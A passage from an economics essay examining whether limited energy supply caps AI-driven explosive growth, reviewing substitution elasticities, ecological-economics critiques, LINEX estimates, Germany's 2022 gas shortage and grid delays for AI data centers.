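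A Baumol effect can also be small. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, projected AI's effect on 65 American industries over the next decade. They found that uneven progress held back total growth only slightly if consumers could switch easily between products or if labor and capital could move freely between industries. In those projections, AI adds at most 0.9 percentage points to annual productivity growth, so the imbalance is much milder than if everything except energy rose tenfold.

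### Getting more from each unit of energy

An economy can also raise its ceiling by using energy more efficiently. If *B* measures the work users get from each unit of energy, *B* × *E* replaces *E* in the CES function, and the ceiling becomes *B* times as high. At σ = 0.5, the ceiling is 20 times today's output with present technology and 40 times if efficiency doubles in every use.

Technical progress that doesn't improve energy efficiency may not raise the ceiling. A robot that works twice as fast but draws twice the power is equivalent to two old robots, so it adds only to *X*, whereas one that does the old work on half the power adds to *B*. With σ below 1, the long-run growth rate of output is roughly the growth rate of energy supply plus that of energy efficiency. If supply were flat and efficiency improved by 2 percent a year, the economy would eventually grow by 2 percent a year,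 no matter how many machines it built. To sustain explosive growth, the growth rates of supply and efficiency would have to add up to about 30 percent a year.

In Casey's model, expensive energy attracts research into efficiency, so this could happen without anyone planning it. The model also makes the historical record harder to interpret. Energy's share can stay constant over the long run because energy is easy to replace, or because researchers keep finding ways to save it. Easy replacement would continue to help however fast the economy grew, but research would help only as long as researchers could keep up and physical limits left room for further savings.

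Today's share has little influence on these results. If energy took 10 percent of spending instead of 5, the ceiling at σ = 0.5 would be 10 times today's output instead of 20. The difference is one doubling of output, which takes less than three years at explosive growth rates. With the share at 5 percent, raising σ from 0.5 to 0.75 would lift the ceiling from 20 to 8,000 times today's output. If energy supply could grow by 30 percent a year along with everything else, there would be no ceiling at any value of σ.

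## Why do ecological economists think energy matters more than its price?

Many ecological economists reject the CES function's use of energy's 5 percent cost share as a starting point. Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen and Herman Daly argued from physics that machines and workers can't replace energy. The physicist Reiner Kümmel and his co-authors estimated energy's output elasticity from historical data, without using prices, and got values between 6 and 15 times its cost share. The economist Steve Keen rewrote the production function so that machines and workers produce nothing without energy. These arguments rest on different evidence and have different weaknesses.

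### The argument from physics

Georgescu-Roegen was a mathematical economist who turned to thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy, in the 1960s. Energy never disappears, but using it degrades it. When a power station burns coal, most of the heat ends up in lukewarm air and water, which cannot run another power station. Physicists call the part of energy that can still do work exergy, and they use entropy to measure how degraded the energy is. Georgescu-Roegen described the economy as a process that turns low-entropy resources into high-entropy waste.

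Georgescu-Roegen also divided inputs into agents and the things they transform. In a bakery, the baker and the oven are agents, and they use up flour and electricity. A better oven may burn fewer loaves, but it can't replace the flour. His former student Daly complained that economists' production functions allowed a cook to make a cake a thousand times bigger from the same ingredients, by stirring faster and using a bigger bowl and oven.

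They were criticizing Solow and Stiglitz's 1974 work on growth with exhaustible resources. Both used the Cobb–Douglas function, which lets an economy replace almost all of a resource if it has enough capital. Georgescu-Roegen called this a "conjuring trick" in Smith's collection *Scarcity and Growth Reconsidered* (1979). With this function (σ = 1) and a 5 percent energy share, an economy could produce today's output with a millionth of today's energy if it slightly more than doubled all its other inputs.

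Solow had made this assumption deliberately. In *Natural resources in the theory of production*, a history of the controversy, Couix (2019) quotes his explanation that the problem was interesting only if resources were essential but output per unit of resource had no upper limit.

Georgescu-Roegen's simplest objection to Solow's model was that building more capital uses up more resources. Couix points out that this doesn't refute the model. Capital in the model is made from ordinary output, which already requires resources, and resource productivity rises quickly enough to make up for the resources used to build it. The objection works only if there is a limit to how much output a unit of energy or matter can yield.

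Georgescu-Roegen did claim that such a limit exists, but his case for it was incomplete. In 1975 he applied Carnot's result, that a heat engine can turn only part of its heat into motion, to extracting fuel and to technology in general. But an oil well isn't a heat engine. The energy that drives the pump doesn't turn into oil, so Carnot's result can't limit the number of barrels it brings up. Daly relied instead on the conservation of mass. A one-kilogram cake needs at least a kilogram of ingredients, but it can be worth $5 or $500, so conservation of mass alone doesn't limit output when economists measure it by value.

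Stiglitz thought the pessimists had to show that substitution would become difficult. He and Solow cited estimates by William Nordhaus and James Tobin that put σ above 1. But Stiglitz accepted that σ might fall as resources became scarcer, and that a curve fitted to data from when supplies were plentiful might not hold when they were scarce. Georgescu-Roegen compared this use of past data to watching one person until age thirty and concluding that he would never develop hardened arteries.

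### What the 1997 exchange settled

The two sides debated directly only after Georgescu-Roegen's death, in a special issue of *Ecological Economics* about his work that Daly edited. Costanza (1997) explains in *Answering Georgescu-Roegen* that the journal gave Solow and Stiglitz the chance to respond because Daly's paper was almost a direct challenge to them.

Stiglitz (1997), in *Georgescu-Roegen versus Solow/Stiglitz*, replied that the models were meant for the next 50 to 60 years, even though their equations ran to infinity. Over that period, he argued, capital can replace resources by reducing waste. A soda can contained far less aluminum than it had a few years before, and a calculator weighing a few ounces did the work of heavy calculating machines. Solow answered that the important thing was to replace exhaustible resources with renewable ones. He thought the entropy law had no immediate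 practical importance for modeling so short a period in so small a part of the universe. Daly replied that the law matters in practice because nobody can burn the same coal twice.

Stiglitz had already set aside very long-run problems, including those arising from thermodynamics, in his chapter for Smith's collection, though some of Daly's allies suspected that he had invented the 50-year horizon later to escape criticism. The horizon is a reasonable defense when growth is slow. An economy growing by 3 percent a year is about four times as large after 50 years. At 30 percent a year, it reaches that size in less than six years and is about 500,000 times as large after 50. A model that suits Stiglitz's purpose may therefore be unreliable for forecasting explosive growth over the same period.

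Neither side denied the laws of thermodynamics, but neither proved its main claim. Couix concludes that Solow and Stiglitz never explained what physical changes the substitution in their models represented, and that Georgescu-Roegen and Daly never connected physical limits to economic value. Even Robert Ayres, a physicist sympathetic to Daly, doubted there was a limit to the services people could get from a given amount of material.

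The exchange produced one useful distinction, which Daly drew between what people can do with existing technology and what they may do with future inventions. With existing technology, output per unit of energy must have a limit because the list of available machines is finite. The Cobb–Douglas function is therefore wrong for large energy losses, though it may still be accurate for small ones. The exchange did not settle whether inventions can keep raising the limit. In 2009 Solow wrote that a move to renewable energy was a more realistic way to think about the very long run than his 1974 exercise, which Couix reads as something of a concession.

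### Estimating energy's importance without prices

Kümmel's group tried to measure energy's importance directly. Instead of reading elasticities from spending, they looked for a production function that would reproduce the growth of output from the recorded amounts of capital, labor and energy. Kümmel, Ayres and Lindenberger, in *Thermodynamic Laws, Economic Methods and the Productive Power of Energy*, used a function called LINEX, because output in it is linear in energy and exponential in ratios of the inputs:

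*y* = *y*₀ × *e* × exp[*a*(2 − (*l* + *e*)/*k*) + *ac*(*l*/*e* − 1)]

Here *y*, *k*, *l* and *e* are output, capital, labor and energy as multiples of their values in a base year, and exp[*x*] means 2.718… raised to the power *x*. The parameter *a* describes how effective capital is, and *c* describes how much energy the capital stock needs when it is fully used. The output elasticities are

- capital: *a*(*l* + *e*)/*k*
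- labor: *al*(*c*/*e* − 1/*k*)
- energy: 1 − *ae*/*k* − *acl*/*e*

The formula for capital reflects the diminishing returns from adding machines without workers or energy to run them. Labor's elasticity falls to zero when capital and energy reach the amounts needed for full automation.

Kümmel and colleagues chose the parameters that gave the smallest squared errors, while requiring that no elasticity be negative. The table shows their average elasticities and later estimates, which run to 2013, from *Energy in Growth Accounting and the Aggregation of Capital and Output* (Kümmel and Lindenberger, 2020). The Japanese figures cover a group of industries that produced about 90 percent of GDP.

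| Economy and period | Capital | Labor | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1960–2000 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| German industry, 1960–1999 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.52 |
| Japanese industries, 1965–1992 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| United States, 1960–1996 | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Germany, 1960–2013 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| German industry, 1960–2013 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.64 |
| United States, 1960–2013 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
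| *Typical cost share* | *0.25* | *0.70* | *0.05* |

If these estimates were right, energy would matter much more for explosive growth than its cost share implies. If capital and labor grew by 30 percent a year while energy supply stayed flat, cost shares imply that output would at first grow by 28.5 percent a year. The initial rate would be 19.5 percent with the American elasticities for 1960–1996 and only 8 percent with the Japanese ones.

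The fitted function accounts for 99.6 percent of the variation in output in German industry and at least 99.9 percent in the other three original cases. Kümmel and Lindenberger (2014), in *How energy conversion drives economic growth far from the equilibrium*, conclude that the Solow residual disappears.

In these estimates, most of the otherwise unexplained growth has moved into changes in *a* and *c* over time. Kümmel and colleagues attribute these changes to human creativity, to which they assign an elasticity with respect to the time elapsed since the base year. For the United States, this elasticity averages 0.10, plus or minus 0.17. In the twentieth year, an elasticity of 0.10 would add half a percentage point to annual growth, which most economists would count as technical progress.

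### Can the data separate energy from everything else?

Output, capital and energy all grew for most of this period, and almost any combination of growing inputs can be fitted to growing output, so a very close fit is weak evidence that the elasticities are right. With constant parameters, the function followed the general trend, but its errors tended to persist from year to year, which often means that the function leaves something out. Letting *a* and *c* change reduced the problem.

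Letting *a* and *c* change over time gives the model extra freedom to fit the data. The Japanese estimate uses eight coefficients to describe these changes, with only 28 years of observations. In the American estimate, *c* changes by a factor of about three, mostly within five or six years around 1977. The energy needs of the country's whole stock of buildings and machines are unlikely to have changed that much so quickly. The estimates for labor are also imprecise. The American figure for 1960–1996 is 0.14 with an error of 0.14, so it is barely distinguishable from zero.

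Causation may also run from output to energy. When sales fall, a factory makes less and uses less electricity. Kümmel and colleagues point out that energy use fell by up to 7 percent in 1973–1975. They say this should have reduced output by only 0.35 percent under the cost-share theorem, but actual losses were up to about ten times as large. But the fall in energy use can't explain the recession if the recession caused it. Fitting energy use and output to one function doesn't show which caused the other.

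Cointegration tests are a better check than a close fit because they look for a stable long-run relationship between series that grow together. Kümmel's group reports that such tests for Germany, Japan and the United States gave elasticities close to the LINEX averages. Research on cause and effect is less favorable. In 2014 Stephan Bruns, Christian Gross and David Stern reviewed the large literature that tests whether past energy use helps predict output, or the reverse. They found no genuine effect in the literature as a whole, but a robust effect of output on energy use in studies that accounted for energy prices.

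An accounting problem could produce large energy elasticities even if the data are accurate. In *The role of energy in production*, Keen repeats Anwar Shaikh's 1974 criticism of production functions. National income equals wages plus profits by definition. If the shares of wages and profits are roughly constant, this definition can be rearranged into a Cobb–Douglas function whatever the technology, so the function fits well because it restates the accounts.

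This could inflate energy's estimated elasticity. Suppose labor receives 70 percent of income and real wages rise by 2 percent a year. By the accounting definition, the higher wages correspond to 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 percentage points of annual output growth. If energy use grows steadily by 3 percent a year and the regression leaves out wages, it may attribute those 1.4 points to energy. The estimated elasticity would then be about 1.4/3, or 0.47, too high.

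Kümmel and Lindenberger defend aggregate production functions by proposing physical units for output, based on the work done and the information processed in making each product. No statistics office collects such data, so they still use GDP and capital measured in money and assume these are proportional to the physical amounts, at least over short periods. Their defense clarifies what they want to measure, but Shaikh's problem still applies to the data they use.

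LINEX is also unsuitable for modeling a large energy shortage. With *a* = 0.255 and *c* = 1.55, it gives the American elasticities for 1960–1996 when all inputs equal 1. If energy then falls while capital and labor stay fixed, energy's elasticity also falls, reaching zero after a 55 percent loss. By that point output is 16 percent lower, and any further loss of energy would raise it. Energy's elasticity also reaches zero if energy stays fixed and the other inputs grow 2.2-fold. Kümmel's group restricts the function to the range where no elasticity is negative, which rules out using it for a tenfold increase in machines and AI workers. The group has since derived a different function that includes a fully automated economy as a limiting case.

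### Limits on machines and shadow prices

Economists object that if all these estimates were right, firms would be wasting enormous amounts of money. Suppose a firm with $100 in sales spends $25 on capital, $70 on labor and $5 on energy. With the American elasticities for 1960–1996, moving ten cents from wages to energy would raise its output by about 68 cents. Profit-seeking firms should keep moving money from wages to energy until they gain nothing more by it.

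Kümmel's group replies that firms can't, because of two technical limits. Machines can't run above full capacity, so an oven designed for 10 kilowatts can't make use of 20. The technology of the time also limits how much firms can automate. In the 1960s, a computer as powerful as a 2009 notebook would have filled thousands of cubic meters, so factories couldn't have automated as much as they did later.

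A firm that maximizes profit within these limits doesn't equate each input's extra output with its market price. It also takes account of a shadow price, which is the value of what the limit prevents it from doing. If input *i* has quantity *X*ᵢ, price *p*ᵢ and shadow price *s*ᵢ, the result is

output elasticity of input *i* = *X*ᵢ(*p*ᵢ + *s*ᵢ) / Σ *X*ⱼ(*p*ⱼ + *s*ⱼ)

where Σ adds up the same expression for all the inputs. Without limits, the shadow prices are zero and the formula becomes the cost-share theorem. With them, energy's elasticity can exceed its cost share and labor's can fall below its own.

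The mathematics is correct, but the shadow prices would have to be very large. To reconcile cost shares of 5 percent for energy and 70 percent for labor with elasticities of 0.35 and 0.14, the ratio of energy's price to labor's, including shadow prices, would have to be 35 times the market ratio. That gap would have to last more than three decades, even though firms replaced most of their machines in that time and could have ordered ones that used more energy.

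A limit also has a shadow price only if it constrains the firm. In *The Sledge on the Slope*, Kümmel and Lindenberger (2013) traced the inputs of German industry from 1960 to 1981, with one further point for 1989, and found that industry moved roughly parallel to the capacity limit without touching it. In ordinary optimization, the shadow price would then be zero.

They answer that firms keep some spare capacity because demand fluctuates, and that contracts and laws make it expensive to dismiss workers. Those obligations could explain why labor adds less to output than it costs, but not why firms would pass up such large gains from using more energy.

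The capacity limit explains why losing energy can reduce output more than gaining the same amount would raise it. If a bakery's oven runs at full power, 1 percent less electricity may mean 1 percent less bread, while 1 percent more electricity adds nothing. The price of electricity lies between the value of the lost bread and zero. Here σ is very low in the short run, so sudden shortages can cause large losses even if energy's long-run elasticity is close to its cost share.

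### Counting useful work

Ayres and Benjamin Warr tried to improve the energy data by measuring useful work, which is exergy multiplied by conversion efficiency, plus the work of animals. They did this because a joule of coal does much less work in an old steam engine than in a modern power station. Furse (2025), in *Are there biophysical limits to technical change?*, gives the example of a coal-fired power station and a light bulb that together turn about 7 percent of the coal's exergy into light. In the CES function, useful work corresponds to *B* × *E*, the energy supply multiplied by its efficiency.

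LINEX reproduces American GDP from 1900 to 1998 with only two constant technology parameters when useful work replaces primary energy. This is much better than fitting a few decades with eight coefficients, and it suggests that improvements in energy conversion account for much of what the changing parameters had captured. Ayres and Warr later obtained similar results for the United States and Japan from 1900 to 2005, excluding 1941–1948. The elasticity of useful work was again far above its cost share, especially after 1950.

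However, useful work already includes much of technical progress. If engineers double the efficiency of motors, the motors do twice as much useful work with the same energy. Better motors also tend to arrive along with better materials, factories and management, and researchers can't separate their effects using a century of data in which they all improved together. The result is good evidence that growth and energy conversion advanced together, but weaker evidence that 1 percent more fuel would have raised output by several tenths of a percent.

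Furse accepts that useful work is important but thinks Ayres and Warr weakened their case by putting it into a neoclassical production function. Furse prefers to split output per worker into three factors: energy delivered per worker (measured as exergy), the efficiency of its conversion into useful work, and output per unit of useful work. These multiply to output per worker by definition, so no regression is needed. Energy delivered per worker has been roughly stable worldwide since the 1970s, so growth in output per worker since then must have come mostly from the other two factors, though the split can't show what caused them to rise.

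### Putting energy inside capital and labor

Keen, working with Ayres and Russell Standish, objected to treating energy as a separate input that firms can trade against machines. In their words, "Labour without energy is a corpse; Capital without energy is a sculpture". Keen starts from the Cobb–Douglas function without energy, *Q* = *A* × *L*^(1−*α*) × *K*^*α*, where *Q* is output and *A* is the level of technology. He then multiplies the number of workers and the number of machines by the useful work that each performs:

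*Q* = (*L* × *E*_L × *η*_L)^(1−*α*) × (*K* × *E*_K × *η*_K)^*α*

*E*_L and *E*_K are the energy used per worker and per machine, and *η*_L and *η*_K are the efficiencies with which they convert it. People can do only about as much physical work as they ever could, so Keen treats the worker's part as a constant, *C*. This leaves

*Q* = *C* × (*E*_K × *η*_K)^*α* × *L*^(1−*α*) × *K*^*α*

The technology term *A* is now the useful work of the average machine, and energy has the same exponent as capital. With *α* = 0.3, 1 percent more energy per machine raises output by 0.3 percent, six times what energy's cost share implies. Keen thinks *α* should be higher. Gregory Mankiw showed in 1995 that a value of two-thirds would resolve several puzzles about differences between countries, although he justified that value by education and the wider benefits of investment, not by energy.

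In the formula, *K* × *E*_K is the total energy that machines use, so the number of machines cancels out. If a country doubles its machines but divides the same energy among them, output doesn't change. If AI workers replace people, their energy use must also be treated as a variable. Output then depends only on the total energy going to machines and AI workers, how it is divided between them, and how efficiently they use it. If the division and the efficiencies stay the same, a tenfold increase in output requires ten times as much energy.

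But energy's large elasticity comes from how Keen wrote the formula, not from any measurement. He could have assumed instead that a machine's output depends on its design, its software and its energy, each with its own exponent. The formula also fits historical data poorly. Keen assumes that energy per machine rises exponentially, but Kümmel and Lindenberger report that energy use per unit of industrial capital fell in the United States and Japan after 1973, and fell moderately in Germany from 1960. Capital measured in money is an imperfect count of machines, but the formula can explain rising productivity after 1973 only if conversion efficiency rose faster than energy per machine fell.

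Keen applies the same idea to the Leontief function, in which inputs combine in fixed proportions. He equates the energy used by a machine with the energy needed per unit of output, on the grounds that both have units of energy. But these are different quantities. An oven, for example, might use 20,000 kilowatt-hours a year and half a kilowatt-hour per loaf.

The new Cobb–Douglas formula also keeps the feature that Georgescu-Roegen attacked. Output is zero without energy, but a country with enough workers could still produce any amount with almost no energy. Keen makes energy's elasticity larger but sets no limit on output per unit of energy.

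### Which argument holds up best?

The argument from physics is the strongest, provided it is restricted to the claim that any given technology has a maximum output per unit of energy. That claim doesn't depend on regressions or on economists' choice of formula. It rules out σ = 1 as a description of very large shortages, but it gives no reason to replace 0.05 with 0.35 as the effect of a small shortage. Keen's version is a useful reminder to count the power that new machines and AI workers need. The LINEX estimates are too uncertain to use in a forecast.

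The physical argument is also compatible with more of Solow's thinking than his critics usually acknowledge. They often quote his 1974 remark that "the world can, in effect, get along without natural resources". Kümmel and Lindenberger also cite his warning that catastrophe is unavoidable if output per unit of resources has a limit close to its present level. Thermodynamics supports the view that any given technology has such a limit, but Georgescu-Roegen and Daly never showed how close it is.

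## What do past energy shortages show?

Physics limits what any given technology can produce from a unit of energy, but past shortages are a better guide to how quickly people will change their technology when energy runs short. These shortages suggest that the elasticity of substitution, σ, is close to zero within a year and much higher over decades. The damage from a shortage also depends on whether people can buy energy, or goods made with it, elsewhere.

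### How quickly do people replace energy?

Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2012), in *Energy-Saving Technical Change*, estimated σ from annual US data for 1949 to 2009. They used a CES function whose two inputs were fossil energy, excluding fuel for private driving, and a bundle of capital and labor.

The difficulty is that energy efficiency, *B*, changes too, and nobody records it. If firms use less oil per dollar of output, they may have replaced it with other inputs or found ways to get more from each barrel. But for any assumed σ, the figures for output, energy use and energy's cost share *s* imply a value of *B* in each year:

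*B* = constant × (*Y*/*E*) × *s*^(−σ/(1−σ))

Suppose the price of oil doubles and firms keep using the same amount to produce the same output, so that energy's share of costs doubles. If σ were 0.8, firms would be expected to cut back sharply, and only a sudden 94 percent fall in energy efficiency could explain why they didn't. If σ is 0.02, a 1.4 percent fall is enough to explain it.

Technology rarely collapses from one year to the next, so Hassler and his co-authors looked for the σ that gave the smoothest progress in both energy efficiency and the productivity of capital and labor. That value was 0.0044, with a standard error of 0.0127, so they couldn't distinguish it from zero. With σ at 0.8, energy efficiency would have had to rise by 350 percent in a single year of the 1990s. The large swings in energy efficiency disappeared only when σ was below about 0.05.

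*Finite Resources and the World Economy* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2021) sets σ, the elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs, at 0.02. In a CES function where energy starts at 5 percent of spending, losing 5 percent of energy would then lower output by 0.9 percent, and losing 10 percent would lower it by 4.5 percent. But the 10 percent loss would also raise energy's share of spending to 90 percent, and the American share peaked at under 14 percent during the oil shocks. So a σ this low is hard to believe for a large shortage. It probably describes ordinary year-to-year changes better.

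Over longer periods, Americans learned to use energy more efficiently. With σ near zero, Hassler and colleagues found that energy efficiency grew by only 0.15 percent a year until 1973, while energy was getting cheaper. It then grew by 3.69 percent a year until 1981, slowed to 1.80 percent when prices fell, and sped up again when prices rose. By 2009, firms got about 2.4 times as much from each unit of fossil energy as in 1973.

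Not all of the measured gain in energy efficiency came from invention. If a country makes less steel and more software, or imports its steel, its output per unit of energy rises, and the method counts the change as better technology. When energy efficiency grew faster, the productivity of capital and labor usually grew more slowly. Hassler and his co-authors attribute this to researchers shifting their efforts toward saving energy. But the oil shocks could also have slowed productivity directly, so the correlation doesn't establish that explanation.

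The growth model of Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson works much like Casey's, in that research into efficiency keeps energy's share constant in the long run. The level of that share is very uncertain. In their 2012 paper it was close to one half if oil was the only energy source and just under 30 percent if there was an alternative. The published version, *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity* (2021), describes the long-run share as modest.

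Other estimates of σ also rise with the time people have to adjust. Berndt's results for American manufacturers imply a σ of roughly 0.2 in the short run, compared with about 0.5 in his earlier work with Wood. (When energy is a small part of costs and output is fixed, the percentage fall in energy use after a 1 percent price increase is close to σ.) In 1976 James Griffin and Paul Gregory compared countries instead of following one over time. They found that capital could replace energy, whereas studies of American data had found that firms' use of the two rose and fell together. Countries with expensive energy have had decades to adapt to it, so differences between countries should be closer to the long-run response.

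Stern and Kander (2010), in *The Role of Energy in the Industrial Revolution and Modern Economic Growth*, studied 200 years of Swedish data and found that capital and labor together were a limited substitute for energy even in the long run, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) below one. They argue that energy now looks unimportant for growth because its supply has expanded so much.

### Germany without Russian gas

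In 2021 Germany bought 55 percent of its natural gas from Russia. On March 7, 2022, eleven days after Russia invaded Ukraine, a group of economists published a forecast of what would happen if the gas stopped. *What if?* (Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, 2024) gives the original calculations and a first look at the outcome.

They assumed that Germany could replace some of the gas from other suppliers but would still have 30 percent less. Gas cost about 1 percent of GDP, so multiplying the two, as in Hulten's theorem, gives a loss of 0.3 percent of GDP. With a CES function and σ at 0.1, which they chose because it was well below published estimates, the loss was 2.2 percent. A detailed model of industries that trade with one another and with other countries gave a loss of less than 0.3 percent. They settled on a range of 0.5 to 3 percent, partly to allow for effects the models left out, such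 as a fall in consumer demand.

Bachmann and his co-authors also had a way to check larger forecasts, by looking at the spending on gas they implied. A severe bottleneck must sharply raise spending on the scarce input, as in Baqaee and Farhi's correction to Hulten's theorem. Bachmann's team thought it unreasonable to expect gas to rise from 1 to 20 percent of national spending. But their own CES calculation implies a rise to about 20 percent, so by this test even 2.2 percent was cautious.

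Many Germans expected something much worse. The head of the chemical company BASF asked whether the country wanted to "destroy our entire economy". People feared that chemical plants would close first, followed by every factory that depended on them. Chancellor Olaf Scholz called it irresponsible to rely on mathematical models that he said didn't work. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) reports that studies paid for by trade unions and business associations forecast losses of 6 to 12 percent of GDP.

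A small difference in σ can produce that disagreement. Moll and his co-authors calculated the effect of a 20 percent fall in gas supply with σ at 0 and at 0.05. The table adds other values of σ, using the same function and a gas share of 1 percent.

| σ between gas and other inputs | Loss of output from 20% less gas |
|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 20% |
| 0.02 | 12% |
| 0.05 | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% |
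| 1 | 0.2% |

Even if engineers are right that hardly any of their equipment could run without gas, the loss from a shortage could still be small. If a few users can switch fuels, close an unprofitable line or import a product instead of making it, the elasticity of substitution (σ) is above zero. Because gas is such a small part of costs, those few responses prevent most of the damage.

Russia reduced deliveries through its main pipeline to Germany in June 2022 and stopped them at the end of August. From July 2022 to March 2023, Germans used about 20 percent less gas than in previous years. Industry cut its use by 26 percent and households by 17 percent. One estimate that adjusts for temperature puts the fall at 23 percent for the second half of 2022, so mild weather doesn't explain it. Germany replaced the rest of the missing Russian gas with gas from other countries, some of it liquefied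 and imported through Dutch ports.

Production in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals and glass fell by up to 20 percent. But Moll and colleagues found that industrial production as a whole hardly declined. Factories further along the supply chain found other inputs, often from abroad, so the chain of closures never happened.

German GDP grew by 1.8 percent in 2022, shrank by 0.4 percent in the last quarter of that year, and then stagnated. To estimate the damage, we need to know how much GDP would have grown with Russian gas. For this, Bachmann and colleagues use the joint forecast that Germany's main economic institutes made in spring 2022. Over the four quarters from July 2022, GDP was 1.9 percent lower than the institutes had expected, and the gap reached 3 percent after a year.

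Interest rates were rising at the same time, so the loss of gas probably caused only part of the gap. But gas was already expensive when the institutes made their forecast, so they had allowed for some of the damage. If the whole 1.9 percent came from using 20 percent less gas, σ was about 0.06. On that assumption, the loss was nine times what the cost share alone would imply, but less than a sixth of the loss in the most pessimistic forecasts.

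Geerolf (2023), in *The "Baqaee-Farhi Approach" and a Russian Gas Embargo*, argued that the March 2022 estimates were strongly biased towards small effects. He was probably right about the lowest estimate, the detailed model's 0.3 percent loss, which Bachmann and his co-authors themselves thought was probably too low. Even if gas caused only half of the gap, the actual loss was about three times as large. The forecasts of collapse were much further from the outcome.

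GDP also leaves out part of what Germans lost. When a country pays more for imported energy, its people can afford less even if they produce as much as before. German real wages fell more in 2022 than in any other year since records began in 1950.

Policy also helped. Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, agrees that the forecasts were correct but notes that they depended on users still having a reason to save gas. If the government had held down the price of every unit, people would have saved less, and officials might have had to ration gas.

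The episode is good evidence against assuming that σ is zero, but it was a fairly small shortage in one country. Gas supplied 27 percent of Germany's primary energy, so 20 percent less gas meant losing about 5 percent of all energy. Germany could also buy gas and gas-intensive products from the rest of the world, which would not be possible in a worldwide shortage.

### Unreliable electricity in poorer countries

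Many firms in poorer countries constantly face energy shortages. Development agencies often treat electricity as a bottleneck for the rest of the economy, and the World Bank plans to double its spending on electricity by 2030. Colmer, Lagakos and Shu tested this view in *Is the Electricity Sector a Weak Link in Development?* (2024, revised April 2026). They call electricity a weak link if improving it would raise GDP by more than Hulten's theorem implies.

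They first collected data on power stations, fuel, workers and electricity output in 100 countries. Power sectors in the poorest countries were about 75 percent as productive as the American one, while their economies as a whole were only about 20 percent as productive as the American economy. Poor countries have little electricity mostly because they have built few power stations, not because they run them especially badly.

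Colmer and his co-authors then built a growth model in which the elasticity of substitution (σ) between electricity and everything else is 0.2. Each economy can build more power stations and more machines that use electricity. During an outage, a firm with its own generator pays more than four times the normal price for electricity, and a firm without one stops work.

One simulation of the model raised productivity in each country's power sector to the level of the world's best and let the capital stock adjust. GDP in the poorer half of countries rose by an average of 1.7 percent, close to the 1.9 percent implied by Hulten's theorem. Removing outages and other obstacles to buying power raised GDP by 2.2 percent on average. The clear exceptions were Ethiopia and Kenya, which have the longest outages in the data. Better productivity in the power sector raised their GDP by about four times as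 much as Hulten's theorem implies, and removing the obstacles raised it by more than 10 percent.

The gains are usually small because, with a low σ, extra electricity is of little use until firms have more machines to run on it. Colmer and his co-authors show when the benefit would be large with a simpler version of the model, in which electricity and other inputs combine in fixed proportions. If the power sector becomes 1 percent more productive, long-run GDP rises by this percentage:

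[*θ*/(1 − *θ*)] × [*λ*/(1 − *λ*)]

Here *λ* is what users pay for electricity, including the cost of outages, as a share of output, and *θ* is capital's share of costs in the rest of the economy. With *θ* at one third, the first bracket is one half. If *λ* is 4 percent, GDP rises by about 0.02 percent, half of what Hulten's theorem implies. The gain exceeds Hulten's figure only if *λ* is above 50 percent.

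They confirmed this in the full model by starting each country with a power sector only 5 percent as productive as the real one. Electricity sales then averaged 41 percent of GDP. Raising the sector's productivity by the same percentage as before increased GDP by 93 percent, compared with 17 percent by Hulten's theorem. So electricity can be a weak link, but only in an economy that spends a far larger share of its income on it than real economies do.

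But when Colmer and colleagues modeled a sudden loss by lowering productivity in the power sector without letting workers or capital move, GDP fell by more than Hulten's theorem implies in every developing country they examined. In an earlier version of the study, Colmer, Lagakos and Shu (2023) also found that electricity looked more like a weak link if outages were unpredictable and firms couldn't insure against them. Much of the damage from unreliable power may therefore come from not knowing when it will fail.

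These results come from a model that uses one value of σ for every country, not from countries that fixed their grids. But field studies point in the same direction. Researchers who followed villages in Kenya and India found that new electricity connections brought little economic benefit.

The most relevant result for explosive growth may be one the researchers included only for comparison. When they raised productivity outside the power sector by the same percentages, GDP in the poorer half of countries more than doubled on average, even though σ was 0.2. The economies could use some of the extra output to build power stations, so electricity didn't stop this growth.

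### Data centers waiting for power

AI companies are trying to expand faster than any national economy. According to the International Energy Agency, electricity use in AI-focused data centers grew by 50 percent in 2025. All data centers together used 485 terawatt-hours that year, and the agency expects them to use about 950 in 2030, around 3 percent of the world's electricity.

Electricity is a small part of what these companies spend. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky 2026), an overview from the research institute Epoch AI, argues that companies able to pay for the chips can probably pay for the power. Suppose a one-gigawatt data center costs $40 billion, including its chips, and lasts five years. That is $8 billion a year. If it runs constantly and pays $60 per megawatt-hour, its electricity costs about $0.5 billion a year, or 6 percent of the total. If the price of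 electricity tripled, that total would rise by only about 12 percent.

Yet many projects can't get power when they want it. In the United States the usual obstacle is connecting to the grid, so developers are planning their own gas-fired power stations. This is expensive. The IEA calculates that a data center relying on its own gas plant needs 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than it uses, to cover breakdowns and sudden changes in demand. Gas turbines are also scarce, after orders rose by 70 percent in 2025. Only about a fifth of the American projects have started clearing land or building. Some companies have moved quickly, though. xAI used gas turbines to get a 140-megawatt data center running in 122 days.

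A cheap input can cause long delays if buyers can't get more of it by paying more. Grid operators generally use a queue and a series of technical studies, rather than bids, to decide when to connect new customers, so the price of electricity doesn't reflect the value of an earlier connection. In the example above, if the company has already bought its chips, each month of waiting wastes about $670 million of equipment, which is more than a year's electricity bill. Energy's cost share understates its importance here for the same reason it does when a government caps the price and rations the supply.

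Some of the missing value appears in other prices. The IEA found that the share prices of gas turbine and electrical equipment makers had become more closely linked to AI, while the energy sector as a whole had not benefited. This suggests that the shortage is of grid connections and equipment, not fuel.

Data centers may also be raising costs for other electricity users. Wholesale prices in a group of mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76 percent higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centers. Ostrovsky notes that some industry observers blame the grid operator's forecasts instead, because prices rose much less in Texas, where data centers are also multiplying.

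The delays haven't stopped the industry from growing. The IEA's main projection for data centers is close to the one it made in 2025, although it now considers very fast growth before 2030 less likely. It also expects a shortage of the memory used in AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027, so more power alone wouldn't remove all the delays.

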